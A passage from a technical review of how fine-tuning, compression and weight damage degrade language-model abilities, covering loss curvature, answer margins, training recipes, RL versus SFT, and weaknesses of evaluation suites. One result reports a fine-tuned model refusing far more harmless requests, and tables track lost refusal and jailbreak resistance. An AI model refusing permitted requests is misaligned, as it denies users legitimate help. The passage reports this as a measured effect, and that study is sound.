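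Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, removed low-curvature directions from OLMo 2 7B to see what depended on them. $H$ is far too large to compute for such a model, so they approximated it for each weight matrix $W$ using two smaller matrices. One summarizes the inputs to $W$ and has eigenvectors $v_j$ with eigenvalues $\mu_j$. The other summarizes the gradients at its output and has eigenvectors $u_i$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. Each pair $(i, j)$ gives one direction, with estimated curvature $\lambda_i \mu_j$. The edited matrix keeps only a set $S$ of pairs:

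$$W' = \sum_{(i,j)\in S} \left(u_i^\top W v_j\right) u_i v_j^\top$$

The set $S$ contains the pairs with the highest curvature, enough to make up 60% of the total. The researchers edited two matrices in each of three late layers, mainly to stop the model from reciting memorized text. The share of memorized passages it could complete exactly fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. The next table shows how the edit affected other abilities, as percentage scores.

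| Test | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.5 | 44.7 | −22.8 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | −17.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | 23.4 | 15.8 | −7.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, computer science | 26.1 | 26.3 | +0.2 |
| PopQA, facts from memory | 80.7 | 59.8 | −20.9 |
| TriviaQA, facts from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 | −13.2 |
| TriviaQA, with a source article | 76.0 | 72.0 | −4.0 |
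| True-or-false logic expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | +4.8 |

The model lost more than half of its above-chance score on MMLU-Pro mathematics, where questions have up to ten options, although the fall in its raw score looks small.

In one GSM8K problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote exactly the same reasoning as the original and correctly found 80 sheep for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse. It then added the three numbers incorrectly, getting 220 instead of 260. Its other answers did not always match the original's so closely, but this one shows that a model can keep its plan for solving a problem and fail only at the calculation.

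The model lost almost as many points on factual recall (PopQA) as on mathematics (GSM8K). It kept its skills in logic and in finding facts in a supplied text, neither of which needs exact recall or calculation. It also retained common facts better than rare ones. Its accuracy in naming companies' chief executives fell by 78%, while its accuracy in naming countries' largest cities barely changed.

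Merullo and colleagues don't know why arithmetic depends on these directions. The model may have memorized many sums, or it may have a precise method of calculating that few other tasks use.

Fine-tuning could disturb these directions without affecting the training loss, because a dataset of friendly replies contains few sums. *Fora* (2026) partially tests this idea. The researchers took a model trained on GSM8K and taught it to translate, while protecting its responses to the internal activity patterns that mathematics problems produce. GSM8K accuracy fell by 0.86 points, compared with 2.27 with ordinary full fine-tuning. It fell by 2.4 to 2.7 points with methods that restricted weight changes without regard to those patterns. These results suggest that the drop in accuracy depends on which directions an update changes, but the differences are small. The researchers also chose the protected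 directions by their use in mathematics, not their curvature.

### How narrowly the right answer wins

Wang and Bagci tested whether skills fail in the same order regardless of the kind of damage. They damaged each of eight chat models, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, in seven ways. Four were random: adding noise to the weights, setting some weights to zero, silencing neurons and removing layers. Developers use the other three to shrink models. Wanda and SparseGPT delete weights, and GPTQ rounds them.

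The researchers tested the models on 16 short-answer tasks, including sums, capital cities, copying a nonsense word and questions from MMLU. They asked every question in four answer formats and increased each kind of damage in stages. They set most of their predictions and pass marks in advance.

Let $m$ be a task in a given format and $c_m(d)$ its chance-corrected score at damage level $d$. This score is approximately

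$$c_m(d) \approx e^{-n_m h(d)}$$

The strength of the damage, $h(d)$, is the same for every task. The fragility exponent, $n_m$, measures how fast a particular task fails. If a task with an exponent of 1 keeps 80% of its original score, then under the same damage a task with an exponent of 2 keeps 64% and one with an exponent of 8 keeps 17%.

The order of the tasks by fragility was very similar across kinds of damage. Within a model, the task effects (each task's fragility, with the influence of format removed) had a median correlation of 0.90 between any two kinds of random damage, and 0.875 between the three compression methods and random damage. The order was also similar across models, except under GPTQ, where the median correlation was 0.095.

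#### The answer margin

The best predictor of a task's fragility was its answer margin, the average gap in log-probability between the right answer and the strongest wrong one. A gap of 2 means that the model gives the right answer about 7.4 times the probability of the strongest wrong one. Tasks with smaller margins failed earlier in all eight models, and the margin explained a median of 63% of the variation between tasks. Two tasks can have the same accuracy but different margins, and in most models the margin was a better predictor than the original accuracy.

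Wang and Bagci give a short argument for why this should be so. Suppose damage shifts a question's margin $m$ by $\sigma(d)\,\xi$, where $\sigma(d)$ is the size of the disturbance and $\xi$ is a random number. The answer stays right as long as $m + \sigma(d)\,\xi > 0$, so its chance of surviving depends only on the ratio $m/\sigma(d)$. For a task with typical margin $\mu$, the exponential formula requires some function $F$ such that

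$$F\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma(d)}\right) = n\,h(d)$$

A function of a ratio splits into one factor for the task and another for the damage only if it is a power. The exponent must therefore follow

$$n \propto \mu^{-\beta}, \qquad h(d) \propto \sigma(d)^{\beta}$$

The median estimate of $\beta$ was 1.95, close to the 2 expected if the strength of damage grows with the variance of the disturbance. With $\beta = 2$, halving the margin quadruples the exponent. The exact law is tentative because the estimates ranged from 0.74 to 3.07 across models and the researchers did this analysis after seeing the data.

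The margin also connects some of the other explanations. A written answer stays correct only if every token in it keeps a large enough margin, so the risk of failure compounds across tokens. Rare facts probably have smaller margins, and they failed earlier than common ones. Adding another number to a sum made it more fragile in all 20 comparisons, even though the models wrote only the final answer.

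#### Choosing an answer or writing one

The answer format affected fragility about as much as the task did. The next table gives the median exponent for each format relative to choosing among given answers.

| Format | Random damage | Compression | Random damage, ignoring the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose among given answers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Write only the answer | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.45 |
| Write the answer in JSON | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.64 |
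| Write the answer twice, separated by a comma | 8 | 6.5 | 1.93 |

In the last column, a reply counts as correct if it contains the right answer in any form, and most of the extra fragility of the two templates disappears. At moderate damage, 83% of the replies marked wrong in the write-it-twice format broke the template, and 79% of those still contained the right answer. Wang and Bagci tested four explanations for why writing an answer twice is more fragile than writing JSON, and none accounted for the difference.

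The gap in robustness between choosing an answer and writing it plainly is less certain. When the researchers assumed that a written answer can never be right by luck, choosing was more robust in only five of the eight models, fewer than the seven they had required.

When every task used the same format, MMLU's knowledge questions, which cover subjects such as history and nutrition, were more fragile than the average task and had only moderate margins. MMLU's apparent stability in other experiments may therefore be due largely to option scoring. Questions about capital cities also test factual knowledge, but they were among the most robust tasks in every model, so "knowledge" is too broad a category to be fragile or robust as a whole.

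Wang and Bagci's audit supports this. In nine of the 13 published rankings of fragile tasks that they could recompute, the gap between tasks shrank, vanished or reversed after they corrected for guessing or compared tasks within one format. For example, when Du and colleagues gave Mistral 7B longer prompts, GSM8K fell by 34.2 points and MMLU by 20.3, but after correction MMLU had the larger loss, at 70% compared with 48% for GSM8K. Mathematics still appeared more fragile in some cases. In models that Shiyao Li and colleagues had compressed to 3-bit weights, GSM8K lost 42%, 34% and 14% at three model sizes, while MMLU lost 38%, 17% and 10%.

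#### Long answers break the pattern

The shared order of fragility did not extend to tasks with long answers. Wang and Bagci tested four models on GSM8K with written reasoning, coding, instruction following and function calling, under random noise and Wanda pruning. Ten of the 16 task-model combinations kept roughly the same rank under both, short of the 75% they had required. In three of the four models, GSM8K was more fragile under pruning than under noise. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether long mathematical solutions are inherently more fragile than knowledge.

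### Random damage is not training

All of this evidence has a gap, because fine-tuning aims its updates at the training answers, while random damage has no goal and compression tries to keep the model's behavior the same. For a change $\Delta$ to the weights, the loss on an old task changes by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx g_{\text{old}}^\top \Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top H_{\text{old}}\,\Delta$$

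where $g_{\text{old}}$ is the gradient of that task's loss. With random noise, the first term averages to zero, so the harm depends on curvature. With a fine-tuning step, $\Delta = -\eta\, g_{\text{new}}$, and the first term becomes $-\eta\, g_{\text{old}}^\top g_{\text{new}}$. It can be positive or negative depending on whether the two tasks pull the weights in opposite directions or the same one. A robust skill can therefore suffer badly if the training data pushes directly against it, and a fragile one can improve.

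IFEval, which measures instruction following, was always among the most robust quarter of the measures in Wang and Bagci's experiment. After fine-tuning, however, it is often one of the first scores to fall, as it was in the chat models trained on new facts. Mathematics scores can also rise after fine-tuning, as they did in many of the models that Harmon and colleagues surveyed.

Merullo and colleagues compared their curvature edit with a method that finds weights to delete by training directly against a set of memorized passages. The second method left multi-step arithmetic almost unchanged, at 27.2%, but reduced the score on sorting words from 13.6% to 0.4%. The curvature edit had no effect on word sorting. Both methods worsened the model's predictions of ordinary text by about the same amount, so the amount of damage doesn't explain why different skills failed.

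Forgetting may still be partly regular in fine-tuning. *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* (Jin and Ren, 2024) fine-tuned models on many tasks and measured how much each task made the model forget each of a set of earlier examples. A few underlying patterns often explained most of these measurements. With a single pattern, models would forget examples in one fixed order, as in Wang and Bagci's formula, but with several, the order can depend on the new task. Jin and Ren could still predict which examples an unseen task would make a model forget.

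Answer format also affects scores after fine-tuning. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that commonsense reasoning scores fell by 3 points in all 12 of their fine-tuned versions. They traced the drop, which looked like ordinary forgetting, to how the test elicited answers. The models still had the ability but expressed it differently when they wrote long replies.

#### What a fine-tuning version would need

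A fine-tuning version of Wang and Bagci's experiment would replace the seven kinds of damage with narrow datasets, such as warm replies, a persona, refusals and a fixed output format. Each dataset would need a neutral control, several random seeds and tests at several points during training. The researchers would ask the same questions in every answer format and correct for guessing. They would also add tests in other languages and tests that require long solutions, and sort the errors in those solutions into missing steps, wrong calculations and unreadable answers.

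The most informative addition would be a noise control. For every fine-tuned model, the researchers could copy the original model and add random noise to each weight matrix, equal in size to the change that training made. Any difference between the two models in which skills fail would come from the direction of the update, not its size. The researchers could also measure answer margins and gradients before training and check which better predicts the skill losses.

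The original design would need a different formula, because the exponential one describes only decline and can't represent a skill that improves. It would also need larger tests. Wang and Bagci used 300 questions per task, which gives a standard error of about 2.3 points at 80% accuracy. That is precise enough for heavily damaged models, but tone training may lower a skill's score by only 1 or 2 points.

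## How much of the loss comes from the training recipe?

The training recipe often accounts for most of the loss. Two recipes can teach a model a new task almost equally well, while one preserves nearly all its other abilities and the other degrades many of them. A large reported loss may therefore come from how hard the researchers trained the model, regardless of the behavior they taught. The best evidence comes from training on skills such as tool use, so applying it to tone or persona is an inference.

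### Two recipes for one task

Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model to choose software tools and fill in their inputs. They compared recipes that differed only in the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and the batch size, which is the number of examples used for each update. The table gives percentage scores, averaged over three runs.

| Test | Before | Rate 0.00001, batch 16 | Rate 0.00005, batch 64 |
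|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use (the new task) | 41.2 | 66.3 | 67.4 |
| IFEval | 73.3 | 69.9 | 40.1 |
| HumanEval | 64.0 | 61.2 | 47.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 47.9 | 45.7 | 36.1 |
| HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) | 62.0 | 61.1 | 58.3 |
| MMLU | 71.8 | 71.6 | 70.5 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 71.0 | 71.8 | 73.3 |
| Average of the six old tests | 65.0 | 63.5 | 54.3 |

The recipes' scores differ by 1 point on the new task, or one question out of 97, and by 9.3 points on the old tasks. The recipe that did better on tool use nearly halved the IFEval score, so a developer who looked only at tool use would have picked it.

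The gentler recipe could learn as much because it made about four times as many updates, each roughly a fifth of the size. With 4,046 examples and two passes, its batches of 16 gave about 500 updates, while the harsher recipe's batches of 64 gave about 125. On science questions, a third pass at a low rate brought only modest gains, so training longer did not fully make up for the lower rate. Stopping the harsher recipe early would not have prevented the damage, which began early in training.

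To choose between recipes, Joshi and colleagues add the two changes together:

$$U = \Delta_L + \Delta_R$$

Here $\Delta_L$ is the gain on the new task and $\Delta_R$ is the change in the average score on the old ones, both in points. For the recipes above, $U$ is $25.1 - 1.4 = 23.7$ and $26.1 - 10.7 = 15.4$. $U$ can hide a large loss in a single ability. In their main experiments the old average covers nine abilities, so a 9-point fall in one of them lowers $U$ by only 1 point, which a small gain on the new task can offset. They also tried a stricter rule, which picks the largest gain that keeps the average loss under 2 or 3 points.

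### Losses that move together

The next table shows how many points each ability changed under the recipe with the best $U$. For each task, Joshi and colleagues chose that recipe from 21 combinations of learning rate and batch size. The science task is multiple-choice chemistry, and the bar exam task is multiple-choice legal reasoning. The last column is for self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), a method explained below.

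| Ability | Science, SFT | Tool use, SFT | Bar exam, SFT | Bar exam, SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New task | +34.6 | +28.5 | +23.3 | +26.7 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | −9.0 | −7.4 | −22.9 | −23.3 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | −2.1 | −2.9 | −19.4 | −2.3 |
| Code (HumanEval and MBPP) | +5.8 | −1.6 | −14.7 | −5.0 |
| Refusing harmful prompts | −2.1 | −3.5 | −12.0 | −6.3 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | −3.6 | −3.9 | −10.9 | −9.8 |
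| Avoiding misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −2.5 | −5.8 | −8.6 | −2.5 |
| Everyday reasoning (HellaSwag) | −0.6 | −1.5 | −1.1 | −1.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Pronouns (WinoGrande) | +1.7 | +2.0 | +0.2 | +1.6 |

The bar exam column may be weaker support for the common claim than it looks, because the tests differ in format. In that column, mathematics lost 27% of its score, while MMLU lost less than 1% of its score above chance. The last four tests in the table use option scoring, and the others need written answers. At the highest learning rate, the written tests fell by 20 to 49 points on average and the option-scored ones by 3 to 8. Joshi and colleagues suggest testing the same abilities in multiple-choice form to find out how much knowledge the models really lost.

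Some of the mathematics loss could also come from the answer format. The mathematics grading required a final answer in a box, whereas the bar exam test uses a special tag. But the science task uses the same tag, and training on it lowered the mathematics score by only 2 points.

The order of the losses depends partly on the model. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, SFT on the bar exam data again lowered the mathematics score by about 20 points, but the code score rose by 7 points and IFEval fell by only 2.

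However, when Joshi and colleagues compared all the runs on a task, changes in most pairs of abilities were strongly correlated, so a recipe that badly damaged coding usually damaged mathematics and refusals too. For every task and both training methods, choosing a recipe using only three tests (MMLU, MATH and one on refusing harmful prompts) led to the same choice as using all nine abilities.

Correlated losses can still differ in size, and changing the recipe can greatly change the gaps between skills without changing their order. In the tool-use experiment, HumanEval fell 2.6 points further than MMLU with the gentle recipe and 15.4 points further with the harsh one. A ranking from a single harsh run can therefore exaggerate differences that would be small with a gentler recipe. Comparing mathematics in one study with knowledge in another is even less reliable, because most of the difference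 may come from the two learning rates.

Thede and colleagues' results in CapTrack seem to show the opposite. The median absolute correlation between losses in different abilities was only 0.21, and just 5% of pairs were highly correlated. But they kept the recipe for each method nearly fixed and varied the model, domain and method, and their measures include habits such as the use of bullet points. Both results make sense if the recipe mostly determines how much a model loses, while the model and data have more influence on which abilities it loses. A few disastrous recipes could also produce much of the correlation Joshi and colleagues report, since this kind of statistic is sensitive to extreme cases.

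### Does training on the model's own answers protect it?

Several researchers attribute the damage to where the training answers come from rather than to the recipe. They think reinforcement learning (RL) protects old abilities because it is on-policy, meaning that the model trains on answers it has just sampled itself.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) give the most careful evidence that reinforcement learning (RL) causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for each method, and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between learning new tasks and keeping old abilities. RL learned the new tasks with almost no loss elsewhere, while SFT reached similar scores only with a loss of old abilities.

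They also found a good predictor of forgetting, which needs no tests of old abilities:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \tau}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)\big]$$

The KL divergence measures how far the fine-tuned model's answer probabilities $\pi$ are from the original model's, $\pi_0$, and is averaged over prompts $x$ from the new task $\tau$. A curve predicting forgetting from this average explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models and 96% in a toy experiment.

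In the toy experiment, a small network saw a picture of a digit and had to name any even digit if it was even, or any odd digit if it was odd. For a picture of a 4, both "4" and "8" were correct. RL let the network keep whichever correct answers it already favored, while SFT pushed it toward an arbitrary set of labels. When Shenfeld and colleagues instead used SFT with the correct labels closest to the network's existing answers, the network forgot even less than with RL. So RL reduces forgetting by keeping the model close to the original, and SFT can do the same if its examples are close to what the model already outputs.

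Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen chat models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Removing RL's penalty for drifting from the original model made little difference in most cases, which points to the sampled answers as the source of the protection. Training on correct answers that the original model had written in advance still caused more forgetting than RL. Writing fresh answers at the start of each pass reduced the loss substantially. (Refusals rephrased in the model's own words had a similar benefit.)

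They explain this by treating the model's distribution of answers as a curve with peaks. SFT must put probability wherever the example answers lie, while RL strengthens good answers the model already gives. In a simulation with a single peak, SFT caused slightly less forgetting than RL. Overlap with the old peak fell by 0.64 under SFT and 0.70 under RL, on a scale from 0 to 1. When there was also a smaller peak near the new task, RL could shift that one and barely change the old peak, while SFT reduced overlap with the old peak by 0.12. A chat model can already write warmly when asked, so tone training may be closer to the two-peak case.

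#### The Qwen3-14B comparison

Huan, Li and colleagues report the largest contrast in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). They trained the base version of Qwen3 14B on 47,000 mathematics problems. The SFT versions learned from a larger Qwen3 model's solutions, with or without that model's long thinking, and the RL version received a reward for correct answers. The table gives percentage scores.

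| Test | Before | SFT with thinking | SFT without thinking | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four tests | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.3 | 53.8 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| CoQA (conversation about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented content) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |
| Average of the last four | 45.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 53.2 |

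RL clearly did better here, but the experiment can't show that SFT had to do so badly. SFT used a learning rate of 0.00005, the same as in the harsh tool-use recipe and 50 times the rate for RL, and a large batch size of 512. Rates for different methods aren't directly comparable, but Huan and colleagues did not search for an SFT recipe that would preserve old abilities. The tests also exaggerate the loss. Random guessing would often give the right judgment on HaluEval, so a score of 2.3% suggests unusable answers more than lost knowledge. Training also started from a base model, so some of RL's gains may come from learning to answer questions at all.

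RL also did better in their survey of more than 20 published models, with exceptions. LIMO, trained with SFT, and DAPO-Qwen-32B, trained with RL, lost about the same amount on tests that need little reasoning, relative to their gains in mathematics.

#### What a gentler recipe changes

Chen and colleagues found that a lower learning rate reduced forgetting, but their models then failed to reach the same score on the new task, even with more passes through the data. Joshi and colleagues reran four comparisons from that paper and searched a wider range of settings, including batch size. The harsh recipes below use the learning rates in Chen and colleagues' published script. All figures are changes in points, with the gain on the new task first and the average change on the old tests second.

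| Model and new task | Harsh SFT: gain | Old tests | Gentle SFT: gain | Old tests | GRPO: gain | Old tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MMLU | +9.3 | −33.0 | +12.1 | +0.6 | +12.0 | −1.2 |
| Llama 8B, IFEval | +22.6 | −25.9 | +18.2 | −1.6 | +21.4 | −2.0 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | +4.3 | −24.0 | +6.2 | −2.7 | +8.7 | −0.1 |
| Llama 1B, IFEval | +26.3 | −20.8 | +24.6 | −3.9 | +21.6 | −0.3 |

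In the first row, a 33-point loss disappears and the model learns more than before, so on-policy training evidently isn't necessary for keeping old abilities. But GRPO, which is on-policy, still gained 3 points more than gentle SFT on IFEval in the larger model and kept old abilities better in the smaller one.

In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin et al. (2026) advise developers to start with a small learning rate. They found that in domain tuning, this greatly reduced the loss of general capabilities while keeping performance in the target domain comparable. But no method they tested completely removed the trade-off.

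*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) introduced SDFT, which brings on-policy training to tasks that have example answers but no reward. As in the self-distillation method that Fu and colleagues used for refusals, a copy of the model guides the training. In SDFT, the copy is slowly updated and is given the example answer instead of a safety prompt. The paper reports that a model trained this way learned three skills one after another while keeping its earlier abilities.

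After Joshi and colleagues tuned both methods for gain and retention, SFT was competitive with SDFT on science and tool use. On the bar exam, SDFT gained 3 more points than SFT and lost 5 fewer on average. With the average loss capped at 3 points, SDFT gained 18.5 points on the bar exam and SFT gained 7.3. SDFT also tolerated a wider range of learning rates, but it used about 1.9 times as much training compute.

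SDFT could still cause severe forgetting at high learning rates. *iSDFT* (2026) suggests this happens because plain SDFT pulls the model all the way to the copy's probabilities, and nothing in the objective limits how far the model moves. This leaves a weaker version of the on-policy view, in which training on a model's own answers makes a bad recipe less likely to be disastrous and can help when a task demands large changes.

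The new results don't refute *RL's Razor*. Joshi and colleagues did not rerun the paper's experiment, which had already covered many settings. A gentle recipe may work for the reason Shenfeld and colleagues give, by keeping the model's answers close to the original model's, but nobody has measured the KL divergence in these runs to check.

### Preference pairs, LoRA and merged weights

In CapTrack's main experiments, preference optimization (DPO) did less damage than SFT, but its learning rate was also five times lower. Thede and colleagues therefore compared the two methods using the same number of examples, mix of subjects, learning rate and effective batch size. SFT lowered scores by 12.7% on average and DPO by 2.7%, so the lower learning rate was not the main reason for the difference.

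DPO and SFT can learn different amounts at the same learning rate, but DPO wasn't simply learning less. In the main experiments, it raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's LegalBench score by 15.4%, compared with 9.6% for SFT. DPO's comparison with a frozen copy of the model probably helps by limiting how far the model drifts from it. DPO's results also count against a strict version of the on-policy view, because DPO trains on a fixed set of answers.

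Applying DPO after SFT recovered many of the losses. Llama's fall in instruction following shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%, and its coverage of expected content went from 14.1% below the original model to 4.8% above it. Mathematics partly recovered, and code did so less consistently. The quick recovery fits the evidence that fine-tuning often suppresses skills without erasing them. Thede and colleagues caution that some of the recovery could be superficial, such as padding that makes an answer seem more complete. In a smaller test on three models, GRPO lowered scores by about 4% on average, a drop similar to DPO's, but it hurt Llama's instruction following and output formatting more than DPO did.

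LoRA has been studied for longer as a remedy. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman and colleagues, 2024) reported early on that LoRA learns less of the new task than full fine-tuning but also forgets less. Later results have been mixed. LoRA preserved coding ability in small base models trained on mathematics but gave no clear advantage in translation. Joshi and colleagues point out that in the coding comparison, Sanyal and colleagues chose their learning rates by performance on the new task, so full fine-tuning at a lower learning rate might have closed part of the gap. Joshi and colleagues didn't test LoRA themselves.

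CapTrack's experiments equally support both halves of the 2024 title "LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less". Thede and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on legal data using LoRA at ranks 8, 16 and 32 and a range of learning rates. Raising either the rank or the learning rate improved legal performance but worsened the losses in other capabilities.

Model merging had the same drawback. In its simplest form, it averages the weights from before and after fine-tuning:

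$$\theta_w = (1-w)\,\theta_0 + w\,\theta_{\text{tuned}}$$

The merged model is the original model at $w = 0$ and the fine-tuned one at $w = 1$. Every merging method that Thede and colleagues tried lowered legal performance as it restored other abilities. Merging after SFT and then applying DPO recovered some of the legal gains, but the trade-off remained. A developer who wants only a slight change of tone may find it acceptable to lose some of the training's effect.

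### One shared curve

*The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation*, from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, gives a possible reason why so many remedies involve this trade. The paper reports that, under fixed training conditions, progress on a narrow task and the decline in general ability follow one shared curve. Many techniques meant to stabilize training mainly change how fast the model moves along it. In a simplified form, if $G$ is general ability and $L$ is the loss on the new task, then

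$$G(t) \approx \varphi\big(L(t)\big)$$

with the same function $\varphi$ whether or not the developer uses the technique. Only the timing changes.

Researchers need to test runs with and without a stabilizer at several points in training, because final scores alone don't show whether the stabilizer worked better than stopping early. Suppose an ordinary run ends with 90% on the new task and 60% on general tests, and a run with a stabilizer ends at 80% and 68%. If the ordinary run also passed through 80% and 68%, stopping it there would have worked just as well.

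The gentle and harsh tool-use recipes don't lie on the same curve, since they reached nearly the same score but lost very different amounts of general capability. This doesn't contradict the paper's claim, which assumes fixed training conditions, presumably including the learning rate and batch size. The LoRA and merging results look more like points on a single curve, although Thede and colleagues did not test for one.

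The paper also reports that two models can move equally far from their original weights and end up with very different general abilities. Joshi and colleagues similarly found that neither the distance the weights moved nor the loss on the new task predicted which recipes would cause severe forgetting.

According to the paper, leaving the curve requires turning the updates toward directions of lower curvature, which improved general ability at the same training performance. This may not protect every skill, because arithmetic relied heavily on low-curvature directions in the experiment by Merullo and colleagues.

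No experiment has yet separated the effect of a tone or persona from that of its training recipe in this way. A fair test would train a warm model and a neutral control at several learning rates and batch sizes, then compare the two under the gentlest recipe that still produces the intended warmth. If the warm model loses no more capability than the control under that recipe, then the recipe is responsible for the loss in harsher runs.

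## Would a standard evaluation suite catch the losses?

A developer who checks a fine-tuned model only with multiple-choice tests such as MMLU will miss many of the losses described so far. A suite of about nine checks should reveal most of the large ones, but detecting small losses takes more questions than many popular tests contain.

### What researchers test

Thede and colleagues compared their CapTrack suite with 13 earlier studies of forgetting, two on continued pretraining and 11 on post-training. The table shows how many of the 13 studies tested each kind of ability.

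| Ability | Studies that tested it |
|---|---|
| Knowledge and skills | 9 |
| Using information in the prompt | 5 |
| Robustness to rewording, new topics or other languages | 5 |
| Reasoning | 3 |
| Following instructions | 2 |
| Willingness to answer | 2 |
| Keeping to an output format | 1 |
| Faithfulness to a source | 0 |
| Completeness of answers | 0 |
| Style and length | 0 |
| Tool use | 0 |
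| Consistency over several turns | 0 |
| Long documents | 0 |
| Citations | 0 |

Half of the rows are empty. The robustness row combines three different things, so fewer than five studies may have tested other languages. Calibration has no row, and CapTrack doesn't measure it. It counts hedging phrases but doesn't check whether the model hedges more when it is wrong.

Papers that introduce a training dataset may test for forgetting less thoroughly than these studies, which were designed to measure it. In *Increasing LLM Coding Capabilities through Diverse Synthetic Coding Tasks*, Abed, Lukic and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on programming problems with written reasoning. They checked for losses in broader abilities with HellaSwag, WinoGrande and MMLU. After training on 25,000 examples, accuracy changed by −0.4, +0.1 and −0.2 points respectively, and they concluded that the training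 preserved general capabilities. All three tests only require the model to choose among given answers.

A badly damaged model can score almost as well as before on the same three tests. Under the harsher of the two tool-use recipes that Joshi and colleagues compared, the average of HellaSwag, WinoGrande and MMLU fell by only 0.9 points, from 68.3 to 67.4, while IFEval fell by 33 points and HumanEval by 17. These three tests therefore can't establish whether the coding models kept their other abilities.

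*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) uses a better set of three tests: ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions), GSM8K and IFEval. The paper includes open-ended instructions because a multiple-choice test alone would miss a loss in the ability to follow them. When a training dataset overlaps with a test, as mathematics data does with GSM8K, the paper leaves that test out of comparisons between datasets. But its summary score is the plain average of the three changes, so a gain on one test can cancel a loss on another.

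### Abilities with no test

In CapTrack, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model's multilingual score fell 16.4% after legal training. A developer who ran only IFEval and MMLU-Pro, where the model gained 0.4%, would have missed this drop. If the score started at 70%, it fell by more than 11 points, far more than chance would explain on a test of about 1,000 questions.

Testing only knowledge would also miss many losses. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned two small chat models, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama 3.2 3B, separately on each of seven tasks and ran nine other tests on all 14 resulting models. Scores fell by at least 3 points in 30 cases. Only five of these were on the three knowledge tests (MMLU, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA), or 12% of the results on those tests. The other 25 were on the six tests of reasoning, mathematics and instruction following, or 30% of the results on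 those.

A test can also cover only half of an ability. After Abro and Tahir trained the Qwen model on WikiQA, a question-answering dataset, it refused more harmful requests (100%, up from 97%) but also more harmless ones (15.6%, up from 2.8%). A test that included only harmful requests would make this look like an improvement.

### Gains that hide losses

An average score can hide losses because fine-tuning often improves some scores while lowering others. Of the 126 results in the same experiment, 55 improved by at least 3 points, 41 changed by less than that and 30 got worse. Yet 13 of the 14 models got worse on at least one test.

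Most of the drops were between 3 and 10 points. In an average of nine tests, a 9-point drop on one test lowers the average by only one point, and an equal gain on another test cancels it. Abro and Tahir therefore call the average the wrong measure for detecting forgetting. Thede and colleagues likewise found that models with almost no average change often had substantial losses in particular groups of abilities.

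The largest fall was on GSM8K, where the Qwen model went from 93.0% to 1.1% after training on medical questions. Even this fall would lower a nine-test average by only about 10 points. A score so close to zero suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers, because a model that was only worse at arithmetic would still solve some easy problems. The paper's repair method, which removes the weaker components of the change in each weight matrix, supports this reading because it recovered about 88% of the fall without using any training data.

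An average across tests can hide a loss on one of them, so developers should report the worst result as well. Within a single test, the overall score can hide losses in the same way, and developers can reveal them by reporting item-level forgetting, the share of items the model answered correctly before fine-tuning but incorrectly afterward.

### Losses that come from the scoring

A suite can also show a loss that didn't happen, for example when strict extraction rejects a correct GSM8K answer because it is in an unexpected form. Code has the same problem. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026) reports a pass rate that fell from 52.4% to 43.1% after fine-tuning on coding tasks. Format or parsing errors, which don't show a loss of programming skill, made up 47.2% of the regressions, and the rest were real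 mistakes.

Format errors still matter when other software has to read the output. A report is most useful when it gives both scores and identifies which one the application depends on.

### Tests that are too small

Every score is an estimate from a limited number of questions. Suppose a model has accuracy $p$ on a test of $N$ questions, before and after training. If the two runs are independent, as if each used its own random set of questions, the 95% margin on the difference is

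$$1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{N}}$$

HumanEval has 164 tasks, so at 60% accuracy the 95% margin of error for the difference between two independent scores is $1.96\sqrt{0.48/164}$, or about 11 points. A fall from 60% to 52% would be within that margin.

Testing the model on the same questions both times allows a more precise comparison. Some questions are hard for the model before and after training, and others are easy both times. These questions add noise when the runs use different sets, but they cancel when the researcher compares each answer with the earlier answer to the same question. Only the answers that change matter. With $F$ and $BT$ as the shares of answers lost and gained, before any correction for guessing, the margin becomes

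$$1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{F+BT-(BT-F)^2}{N}}$$

The next table applies both formulas. The last column assumes that 10% of answers change, split about equally between gains and losses.

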